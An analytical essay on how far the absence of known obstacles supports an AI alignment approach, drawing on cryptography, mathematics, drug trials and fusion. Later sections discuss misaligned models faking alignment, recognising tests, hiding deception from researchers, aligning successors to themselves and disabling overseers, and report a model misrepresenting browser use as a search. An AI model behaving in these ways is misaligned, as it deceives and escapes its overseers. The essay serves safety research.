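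Bernstein tested the hypothesis that at least 90% of the systems that survive a round of public review are secure, and gave its rationale as "Come on, how long does attack development take?" Of the 48 systems that survived, 12 later failed. If each had independently had a 10% chance of failing, 12 or more would have failed in only about one in 450 such competitions. But the failures were not independent. One paper broke four systems that used the same kind of mathematics, and two other papers broke two systems each, so the 12 failures came from only about seven discoveries.

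The attack papers for ten of the 12 systems date from 2020, and Bernstein's list has none from 2021. The other two systems, Rainbow and SIKE, were broken in 2022. The Rainbow attack recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

A search for obstacles to an alignment approach will probably have a lower d than this one did, because cryptographers agree on what counts as a break, have a complete specification to attack, and can often check a claimed break by running it. But cryptosystems are held to a strict standard, failing if any attack beats a precise threshold, so the 25% isn't a forecast of how many unrefuted alignment approaches will fail.

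### Why every selection looks perfect at first

None of the 28 systems NIST chose had a known break at the time, because NIST had excluded the ones that did. Bernstein points out that any process that excludes publicly broken systems will seem to have a perfect success rate at the moment of selection, even if some of its choices are breakable. It takes time for attackers to publish results that correct this impression, which is one reason he studied NIST's 2019 choices and not its later ones.

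SIKE, a system based on maps between elliptic curves, had survived scrutiny since 2017, and one review had given reasons to think that attacks on it would take more computing resources than its designers claimed. In 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that took about ten minutes on a single processor core to break a version meant to match the security of AES-128. Another pair of researchers independently reported a fast attack, and later work broke a much larger version in 11 seconds.

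A list of currently favoured alignment approaches has the same bias, because researchers drop or repair an approach once they accept that it has an obstacle.

### Where the attackers looked

NIST's choices did worse than the systems it passed over. If it had picked 28 of the 48 unbroken systems at random, the chance of a result this lopsided would have been less than 1%, although that calculation again treats the failures as independent. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast systems, and that making a system faster may make it less secure. Another possibility is that NIST's choice led cryptanalysts, the people who try to break such systems, to focus on the selected ones. In that case the 10% failure rate of the unselected systems partly reflects a weaker search. He notes that both explanations could be true, and proposes studying how cryptanalysts spend their time.

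If attention does make this difference, a neglected alignment approach can easily look safer than a popular one.

The attackers also concentrated on attacks that use ordinary computers. NIST held the competition because of quantum computers, yet none of the breaks that Bernstein counted used one. Quantum attacks may threaten very few of these systems, or they may be too difficult to find. He also found evidence that the rules discouraged people from looking for them. An attack counted as a break if it took fewer than about 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations or fewer than about 2⁶⁴ quantum operations. For almost all submissions, the best known attacks were closer to the ordinary threshold, so cryptanalysts had more reason to work on ordinary attacks.

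In one case, researchers found faster non-quantum algorithms for a problem that many of the submissions relied on. They estimated that quantum versions would beat earlier quantum attacks, but stressed that their work did not invalidate the submissions' claimed security levels. Bernstein says nobody published a concrete analysis of the quantum version for years. The absence of quantum breaks was therefore weaker evidence of security than one might expect from the size of the competition.

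### A new quantum attack on lattices

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack that an unreleased Claude model had found. The attack concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use lattices because some questions about them, such as which grid point is closest to a given position, seem very hard to answer. Structured lattices follow an algebraic pattern that makes a system more efficient but may give attackers something to exploit. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices. These standards developed from Kyber and Dilithium, two of the 28 systems that NIST selected in 2019.

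The new algorithm solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. A structured lattice has some number of components, each of size n. If the number of components stays fixed, the running time is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had seen the results two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones against the NIST standards. Breaking even their smallest versions with this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The speed-up appears as n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and add components to reach higher levels of security. CIRG expects others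 to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. After assessing Anthropic's results, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better ordinary attack on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG treats this as "meaningful evidence" that the main unstructured systems can withstand quantum computers. The inference is reasonable because the same search found something new about a closely related problem, so it is less likely that the search was too weak to find an attack. Similarly, in the earlier example of two alignment approaches, finding an obstacle to one made the absence of known obstacles to the other more convincing. Some of Anthropic's other results also strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices,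 so CIRG did not have to rely only on the failure to find better attacks.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda was more hopeful about the NIST standards themselves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he wrote that the lattice result should, if anything, give people confidence, because it suggests that AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this is the best they found. Outsiders can't yet judge how much confidence is justified, and CIRG asked the companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each.

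### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

Two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, US officials announced a different set of discoveries. In a statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA described the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat" and told the operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster.

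Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", and that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. They did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Most of what is public about the target comes from inference and unnamed sources. Valsorda compared the NSA's new guidance with its earlier recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* report that the weakness affects a weaker version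 of elliptic-curve cryptography and that an attacker would not need a quantum computer. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) adds that Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Nobody has published how much an attack would cost.

*Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, describes an algorithm for attacking elliptic curves that researchers in Bochum posted publicly in late October. For a very large curve, it would recover a secret key faster than the exponential-time methods that were previously the best in general. Those methods need about 2¹²⁸ operations for P-256. The researchers don't say how many operations their algorithm would need for P-256, and nobody has publicly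 shown that the undisclosed weakness is related to it.

The Bochum algorithm builds on the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic separately published in October. Computer scientists had long assumed this hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with many yes-or-no variables, in less than exponential time. According to CIRG, the same refutation also led to slightly faster ordinary attacks on structured lattices. Two seemingly unrelated kinds of cryptography therefore lost some of their theoretical security at almost the same time.

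Elliptic-curve cryptography dates from the 1980s and came into wide use in the early 2000s. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts that the NSA urged people in 2005 to switch to it from RSA, an older system whose security probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic curves were more efficient and had smaller keys. Those keys were safe only if attackers had nothing much better than the known general methods, so users were relying on the lack of known better attacks for the system's efficiency as well as for their trust in it. RSA already needed larger keys because of known factoring methods. The NSA still accepts RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, along with some larger elliptic curves.

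Decades of attacks by skilled people were still evidence, because they ruled out many weaknesses. Even now, nobody has publicly recovered a P-256 key by these means. But the attackers shared a body of techniques, so each further year of failure added less evidence than the one before. A new kind of searcher found in months what they had missed, or at least what nobody had made public.

That last qualification matters because someone can find a flaw without making it public. According to the report that Tangermann summarizes, Anthropic had known about the elliptic-curve weakness since at least October, but the public didn't hear of it until December. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, had known even earlier. The companies had good reasons to tell the government first, but in the meantime everyone else saw no sign of a weakness that had already been found.

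Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules that would let it see the findings of any future work first. If those rules take effect, a year without a published attack will be even weaker evidence of security than before. The same would be true in alignment if the companies with the strongest models kept the obstacles they found to themselves.

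### Old conjectures settled in 2026

Mathematicians also rely on long searches that have found nothing, although they don't accept them as proof. A conjecture that has lasted for decades without a counterexample often comes to seem true. AI systems helped to settle several famous ones in 2026:

- Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in a plane can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Shein (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, reports that an OpenAI model proved him wrong.
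- The Jacobian conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches small volumes, then another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.
- The polynomial Hirsch conjecture says that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Gil Kalai (2026) announced OpenAI's disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.
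- The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. A Claude model built an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no.
- The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, lie on a single line. A proof found with AI settled it in November, and it is true.

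Only one of these five turned out the way a long absence of counterexamples would suggest, and the exponential time hypothesis also failed. But a handful of famous cases can't show how often old conjectures are false, partly because people remember surprising results, and partly because some counterexamples are short enough for an AI system to find and for others to check quickly.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 is a better sample, because it covers 372 problems across most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. It classes the rest as general results, which either prove or disprove a universal statement. The share of disproofs is therefore probably higher than 21%, but nobody has published separate counts of proofs and disproofs. The count still suggests that the famous cases exaggerate how often counterexamples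 turn up.

Even this sample is selective. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the more than 3,600 without a published result may differ from the ones it solved. Leech and colleagues report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Only ten of the results come with a summary of what the model tried. Outsiders thus know very little about the failed searches, a gap that CIRG wants AI companies to fill in cryptography.

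### What decades without a counterexample were worth

When a conjecture has been open for a long time, mathematicians have failed to find either a counterexample or a proof. Suppose they make 1,000 conjectures, half of them true. Over 50 years they prove 90% of the true ones and find counterexamples to 90% of the false ones. That leaves 50 true and 50 false, so a conjecture that is still open still has a 50% chance of being true, because the lack of a proof offsets the evidence from the lack of a counterexample.

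Decades without an answer make a conjecture more likely to be true only if mathematicians are better at finding counterexamples than proofs. If they start with 500 true and 500 false conjectures, then prove 80% of the true ones and find counterexamples to 95% of the false ones, 100 true and 25 false conjectures remain open. Each open conjecture then has an 80% chance of being true. If the two rates are reversed, the chance is 20%.

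The Jacobian conjecture shows how poor searches can be at finding counterexamples. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Any competent mathematician could have confirmed it decades ago if someone had written it down. An obstacle to an alignment approach might be just as easy to verify once found, so we can't assume that someone would already have found a simple flaw.

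A search's methods matter as well as the effort put into it. Quanta Magazine describes how an AI solved one of Erdős's problems using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. People who never tried that branch might have worked on the problem for many more years and made little progress.

The age of a problem isn't a reliable measure of how much effort has gone into solving it. Epoch AI points out that many of the more than 1,200 problems Erdős posed never attracted much attention, and some of those proved easy once someone made a modest attempt. Mathematicians have studied others so intensively that they became central to whole fields. An alignment approach that has gone unrefuted for ten years could likewise have been studied intensively or barely examined.

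The Riemann hypothesis had more evidence behind it than its age. Computers had checked trillions of zeros and found every one on the critical line. But there are infinitely many zeros, so a counterexample could have lain beyond the reach of any computer. The zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and OpenAI's October release includes a proof that none of them lies within an eighth of either edge. This ruled out counterexamples in a quarter of the strip at every height, which checking more zeros could not have done. The proof of the full hypothesis came the following month.

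### What has survived

As of November 2023, 36 of the 69 post-quantum submissions had no published break. Besides Kyber and Dilithium, they include Classic McEliece (based on error-correcting codes), SPHINCS+ (hash functions) and FrodoKEM (unstructured lattices). Some of these systems have now also withstood AI-assisted attacks, though outsiders can't tell how much effort went into attacking each one.

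The full AES cipher also remains unbroken. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports that in July Claude found weaknesses in reduced versions of AES and in a candidate for quantum-resistant cryptography, but compromised no system in use. Attacks on reduced versions show how close searchers have come to breaking the full cipher, which is more informative than knowing only that no one has broken it.

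Of the problems that cryptography relies on, factoring has perhaps been studied the longest, for about 350 years. SMBlog infers from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, or have possibly even proved that it is hard. The inference is tentative. Soghoian reports that the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed on the discoveries, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA in any case.

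Of the 28 systems that NIST selected in 2019, 18 had no known break by 2023, but 12 of those 18 use lattices, so one attack could break them together. A powerful enough general attack on lattices would raise the failure rate among the 28 from 36% to 79%. CIRG therefore recommends that NIST standardize systems with more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. It also encourages people to combine systems that rely on different mathematics, so that their data can stay safe if one system fails.

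## Obstacles that appear only at larger scale

Cryptographers can attack the same systems that people use, but alignment researchers can't yet test an approach on the systems it is meant for. Even a search that would very likely find any obstacle affecting today's systems can miss one that appears only at larger scale.

An obstacle may appear only at larger scale because it occurs rarely, so a small test is unlikely to include a single case. It may also depend on something that only a larger system has, in which case the probability d of detecting it in a smaller system is zero however carefully people look. Medicine, physics and mathematics all have well-documented failures that were discovered only after years of work or large investment.

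### A heart drug that raised the right number

People with more HDL, or "good cholesterol", tend to have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL, the "bad" kind. Blocking CETP had prevented artery disease in rabbits. According to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, torcetrapib raised HDL by 60–100% and lowered LDL by up to 20% in early human studies.

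Pfizer then ran a phase 3 trial, the large final test of whether a drug helps patients. All 15,067 participants took a statin, and about half also took torcetrapib. In the torcetrapib group, HDL rose by 72% and LDL fell by 25%, as the earlier studies had suggested. But 93 people in that group died, compared with 59 in the statin-only group, and Pfizer stopped the trial on 2 December 2006. Half the participants had been in it for less than 18 months. About a month earlier, the trial's safety board had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). Foley (2006), in *Pfizer takes its medicine after cholesterol disaster*, reported that Pfizer had spent $800 million on the drug and lost $21.3 billion in market value.

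The earlier studies were too small to reveal the deaths. About 7,500 people took torcetrapib, and there were 34 extra deaths among them, or roughly one for every 220 people. If 200 volunteers had taken it for the same length of time, about one extra death would have been expected, which nobody could have told apart from chance.

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which was one visible warning sign. MM+M's *Torcetrapib's failure raises new questions* reports that days before the trial ended, Pfizer's research chief told analysts that the benefit from HDL "should overwhelm" this effect. Two smaller trials used ultrasound to see whether the drug slowed the thickening of artery walls, and found no significant benefit. But they ran alongside the main trial, and their results came out only after it had closed (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss's 2019 review, *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition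 for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*).

Researchers disagreed about the cause of the failure. The trial's investigators found signs that torcetrapib raised aldosterone, a hormone that increases blood pressure, which would mean the problem was specific to that drug. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects can't be the whole explanation, because they would have had to increase mortality by about 125% to cancel out the benefit expected if the theory about HDL had been right.

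Later drugs support that view. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 25% and evacetrapib more than doubled it, but neither prevented heart attacks. Anacetrapib also doubled HDL, but it did reduce heart attacks and similar events by 9%. Armitage and colleagues point to genetic studies in which variants of the CETP gene lowered risk only if they also reduced the harmful particles. So torcetrapib probably had two obstacles. It was toxic in a way that only a large trial could reveal, and raising HDL didn't protect people.

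Having learned from the first obstacle, the makers of anacetrapib checked for effects on blood pressure and aldosterone, then designed a study of 1,623 patients to rule out a 25% increase in heart attacks and similar events. The drug passed, but it turned out to build up in body fat, and its makers did not seek approval.

Drug developers still meet the second kind of obstacle. In November 2026, the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reported that pelacarsen lowered another particle linked to heart disease by 78% in a trial with more than 8,300 patients, but did not reduce heart attacks and similar events. AI safety tests also rely on substitute measures, because nobody can directly measure how a future system will behave when the stakes are high.

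### Fusion at a new energy

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. This produces X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel about two millimetres across. The National Ignition Campaign, which ended in September 2012, aimed for ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver.

Physicists had tested parts of the design on earlier lasers and used the results to improve their computer simulations. But the new facility could deliver about 60 times as much energy, so they had to rely on the simulations to predict what would happen there. The simulations predicted ignition. The experiments produced between a tenth and a third of the fusion yield found in simulations of those same experiments.

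The capsules collapsed unevenly, and shell material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. One cause was the extremely thin plastic membrane that held each capsule in place. Its designers had expected it to make little difference, but it left a small disturbance on the capsule's surface that grew during the collapse. Physicists had known about this type of instability for decades but had underestimated it. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had warned in 2005 that the first attempts were unlikely to succeed.

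The National Ignition Facility cost about $3.5 billion and achieved ignition ten years late. On 5 December 2022, its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. By then, physicists had used what they learned from many failed shots to change the capsule material, the cylinder around the capsule, and the laser pulse. They could keep trying because a failed shot used up little more than a target and some laser time. An alignment approach that fails on a very capable system may leave people unable to try again.

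### Arithmetic that can describe its own proofs

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert wanted to derive all of mathematics from a fixed set of axioms. He also wanted to prove, using only simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that those axioms could never lead to a contradiction. Many of his followers also expected the axioms to settle every mathematical question.

Early results were encouraging. In 1927 John von Neumann proved that a restricted form of arithmetic has no contradictions. Two years later Mojżesz Presburger showed that a set of axioms for whole numbers with addition but no multiplication settles every question anyone can state in those terms. Thoralf Skolem soon described a similar result for multiplication without addition. In September 1930 Hilbert ended a speech in Königsberg with the words "We must know, we will know".

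Kurt Gödel had announced the first of his incompleteness theorems in the same city the day before, and he published both in 1931. They apply to any consistent system that contains enough arithmetic, including both addition and multiplication, and has axioms that a mechanical procedure can list. In such a system, statements about numbers can encode statements about proofs. Gödel used this to build a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof". The system can't prove that statement, which is therefore true. The system also can't prove its own consistency. Hilbert's simple methods seemed to be a small part of what such a system can do, so they couldn't prove its consistency either.

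Mathematicians could have studied addition alone for another century without meeting incompleteness, because it doesn't arise in arithmetic with only addition or only multiplication. The loss was modest. Some very good mathematicians spent about a decade on Hilbert's program, and much of their work became the basis of modern proof theory. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, but he needed a stronger principle than Hilbert had wanted to allow.

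AI systems may also cross thresholds of this kind. For example, a system has to recognize when people are testing it before it can behave well just for the test. Experiments on a system without this ability can't show whether a more capable system would behave that way.

### How often small-scale results carry over

Failures like these are easy to find because people write books and official reviews about them. Drugs that work the same way in 15,000 patients as they did in 200 rarely get that attention. As with famous conjectures, we can estimate how often such failures happen only if we count the successes too.

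Drug development provides an example. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, and two data companies followed 1,928 drug programmes that completed or abandoned phase 3 between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 57.8% went on to an application for approval. The other 42.2% stopped at this stage, some of them for commercial reasons.

Only 28.9% of 4,933 programmes advanced from phase 2, the smaller trials that come before phase 3. At these rates, if 1,000 drugs entered phase 2, about 289 would reach phase 3, where 167 would succeed and 122 would fail. If every drug that failed in either phase had a real flaw, phase 2 would have caught 711 of the 833 flawed drugs, a detection probability of about 0.85. Even with a search this good, 42% of the drugs that pass phase 2 still fail in phase 3, because only about one in six of the drugs entering phase 2 was sound.

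These rates aren't a forecast for alignment, because phase 3 tests a drug on the same species as phase 2, with more people and for longer, while an alignment approach has to work on systems that differ from those in the tests.

The Higgs particle shows that a theory's predictions can hold far beyond the conditions in which people have tested it. Physicists proposed the particle in 1964 to help explain how some elementary particles get their mass. They came to expect it largely because nobody found a satisfactory alternative, which makes it a favourite example of the No Alternatives Argument. Two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider found it in 2012.

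But physicists had more evidence for the Higgs than the lack of an alternative. The theory that predicted it had correctly predicted other particles, and precise measurements of those particles suggested roughly how heavy the Higgs should be. Calculations also showed that without the Higgs, or something else with the same role, the theory would give probabilities above 100% for some collisions at energies the collider could reach, so something new had to appear. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of what must happen in systems more capable than today's.

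Many physicists had expected the same collider to find the extra particles predicted by supersymmetry, partly because they saw no better solution to a puzzle about the Higgs's mass. The collider found none of these particles in its first decade.

### Whether AI has reached the hard part

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argued that this success is weak evidence about the hardest parts of alignment, because researchers have mostly not encountered those parts yet.

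One hard part of alignment is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. If people can read a record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, they can find a problem, try a fix and check the result. They lose that ability once the model's actions are too complex for them to understand. In late 2025, Hubinger thought that models had not yet reached this point. AI systems have since found proofs and cryptographic attacks that had eluded experts for decades. People can still check a proof, but they may not be able to check a business plan or a safety study.

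The other hard part is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger described three ways this could go wrong and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| Possible cause of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict huge amounts of text | 5–10% | Looking unlikely, now 1–5% |
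| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) that favours a misaligned persona, or character | 10–15% | Met only in its easy form |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Mostly not met yet |

He calls the misaligned personas seen so far easy because the models revealed them, either by writing down their bad reasoning or by misbehaving in invented scenarios meant to tempt them. He expects more capable models to hide misalignment better, partly because training will shift from favouring personas modelled on fictional AIs to favouring ones based on the model's own idea of how a real superintelligence would act.

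He worries most about long tasks, such as the job of an AI chief executive. Training a model to run a business for years would reward it for gathering resources and influence, and enough of that training could turn it into an agent with lasting goals of its own. Most such agents would have a reason to fake good behaviour, so that training doesn't change their goals. Once a model is faking, its rewards no longer depend on its real goals, so those goals can change in any direction.

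Hubinger counts evidence from current models where he thinks it is relevant, which is why he lowered the first estimate. But this doesn't much change the chance of avoiding all three causes. If we take the middle of each range and treat the causes as independent, that chance was about 63% in early 2024 and is 66% with the lowered estimate. Even if experiments on current models completely ruled out the first two causes, it would rise only to 78%.

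One critic replied that today's systems already contradict the classic account of AI risk, since their intelligence looks much more like human intelligence than like ruthless optimization. The critic also argued that no single model will be far enough ahead to take over, so people can fail many times and learn from it, as bridge builders do, and that each well-aligned model can help align a slightly smarter successor. The critic cited an experiment in which people without expert knowledge, helped by AI systems that had some, successfully supervised a stronger misaligned model.

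Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope and might well work. But he worries that a misaligned model doesn't need to take over the world itself. If developers use it to design the next model, it could align that model to itself and leave the takeover to its successors. He also argued that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between each model and its successor keeps widening. Another commenter objected that this depends on how capabilities are measured. The length of task that AI systems can complete grows exponentially, but scores that combine many benchmarks have risen in a roughly straight line. Neither measure was designed to show how hard it is for one model to supervise the next, so this part of the dispute remains open.

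In a separate debate, another safety researcher argued that failures would grow larger from one generation of models to the next, so if models were becoming deceptive, people would see many harmful incidents well before a catastrophe. The researcher claimed only that the failures of current methods would be visible, and didn't expect those methods to be good enough.

The best reply in that debate used two levels of capability. Suppose AI systems above level X can reliably hide their intentions, and systems can take over only above a much higher level, Y. Researchers could study deceptive systems only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Even just below X, if a fix seemed to work, researchers couldn't be sure whether it had removed the deception or made it slightly harder to detect.

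Nobody knows where levels X and Y lie. If X is above Y, or close to it, the critics are right that current and near-future systems will provide good warning. If X is far below Y, the absence of incidents will be weak evidence for a long time.

### Methods with no particular reason to break

In December 2022 Christiano discussed a similar question with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour expected sudden changes in how AI systems work that would cause methods developed in the laboratory to fail. For example, a system might start keeping notes on the internet, and interpretability tools applied to its network would no longer find all of its knowledge.

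Christiano asked why a change in how systems store information should come at about the same time as the ability to cause a catastrophe. If such changes are common, researchers can study them in systems that are still harmless. He advised looking for methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic. If an approach depends on understanding a model's internal workings, researchers can test whether they understand those of current models. If it depends on a model being unable to tell a test from real use, they can check whether current models can tell the difference.

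They also disagreed about using AI to supervise other AI. Alfour imagined a supervisor that can judge plans one day ahead and a planner that learns to plan years ahead. The supervisor approves a harmful plan because it can't foresee the consequences. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan that far ahead, and why the supervisor hadn't learned to judge such plans. In his design, both are parts of the same network and learn from the same data, so whatever improves one should usually improve the other.

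Training on human ratings fails Christiano's test, because there is a clear reason for it to break once systems can mislead the people who rate them. He accepted that some failures depend on a system's power. A model that would gain by disabling its overseer may have no reason to try until it can succeed. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in advance. For models that deceive their trainers to pursue long-term goals, he put the chance of studying the problem in advance only somewhere above 50%, assuming it arises at all. If that chance were exactly 50%, and such deception were the only possible obstacle, the blind share would be 0.5. Even unlimited searching could then raise an approach's chance of scaling from 30% to at most 46%.

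Choosing methods this way seems sensible, since it avoids approaches that people already expect to fail at the worst moment. But "no particular reason to break" means that nobody has found an obstacle, and how strong that evidence is depends on how well people have looked. Axioms can settle every question about addition but not every question about addition and multiplication together, and in 1929 nobody knew a particular reason to expect this difference.

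Alfour's deeper concern was that even a well-aligned model could become part of a larger system of AIs and tools that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that methods such as interpretability wouldn't help much with that.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have made more progress on behaviour that current models already show, but too rarely for an ordinary test to catch. Under the rule of three, it takes a huge number of clean trials to show that such a behaviour is very rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small test by estimating, for each request, the probability that the model will give a harmful answer, even if it refuses almost every time.

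Jones and colleagues then look at how this probability rises among the riskiest requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have about a 0.2% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. In general, if Q(n) is the probability for the riskiest one in n requests, then −log Q(n) falls as a fixed power of n. They estimate that power from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

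The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast fairly accurately how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not reflect what a model would do in practice.

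The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while real ones can involve billions of requests. A forecast based on ten requests can also change a lot with a different sample. The method assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, which won't hold if attackers adapt.

Newer methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correcting for how much less likely the original is to give them. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have only about a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer.

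In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce unusually long answers, a tenth of those produce very long ones, and a tenth of those produce extremely long ones, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. At each stage, they search near the worst prompts from the previous stage. They needed as few as 200 answers from a model, but they generated their prompts by an artificial procedure, and the results varied considerably with the prompts. They therefore warn against treating their estimates as failure rates in real use.

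All these methods study a model that already exists. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a new OpenAI model would behave once people were using it. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new one write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. When the frequency of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time.

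The realistic setting also made the tests harder to recognize. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It labeled simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

For GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and it happened in 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they think they can reduce.

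A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias. But this would not be enough if a new model had abilities that created new dangers and the old conversations gave it few chances to use them. They caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

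## How research programmes respond to obstacles

Researchers seldom abandon an approach when they find an obstacle. They change part of it, add a condition or claim less for it, and if the change deals with the obstacle, the approach again has no known obstacles. Their absence may therefore mean that the approach's supporters solved the ones they found, or that they redefined their claims to avoid them.

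### Repairs that predict something new

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, proposed a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. He judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these are the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Each programme also has a protective belt of assumptions around the core that scientists are willing to adjust, such as how heavy the planets are, how the atmosphere bends light and how the instruments work.

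Newton's laws predict where a planet will appear in the sky only when combined with other assumptions. If the planet turns up somewhere else, at least one of the laws or assumptions is wrong, but scientists can choose to blame the assumptions. Lakatos invented a story about an astronomer who always makes that choice. A small planet strays from its calculated path, so he suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When a new telescope finds nothing, he suggests that a cloud of dust hides the unseen planet. When a satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. He never has to give up Newton's theory, and confirming any of his suggestions would have been a triumph for it.

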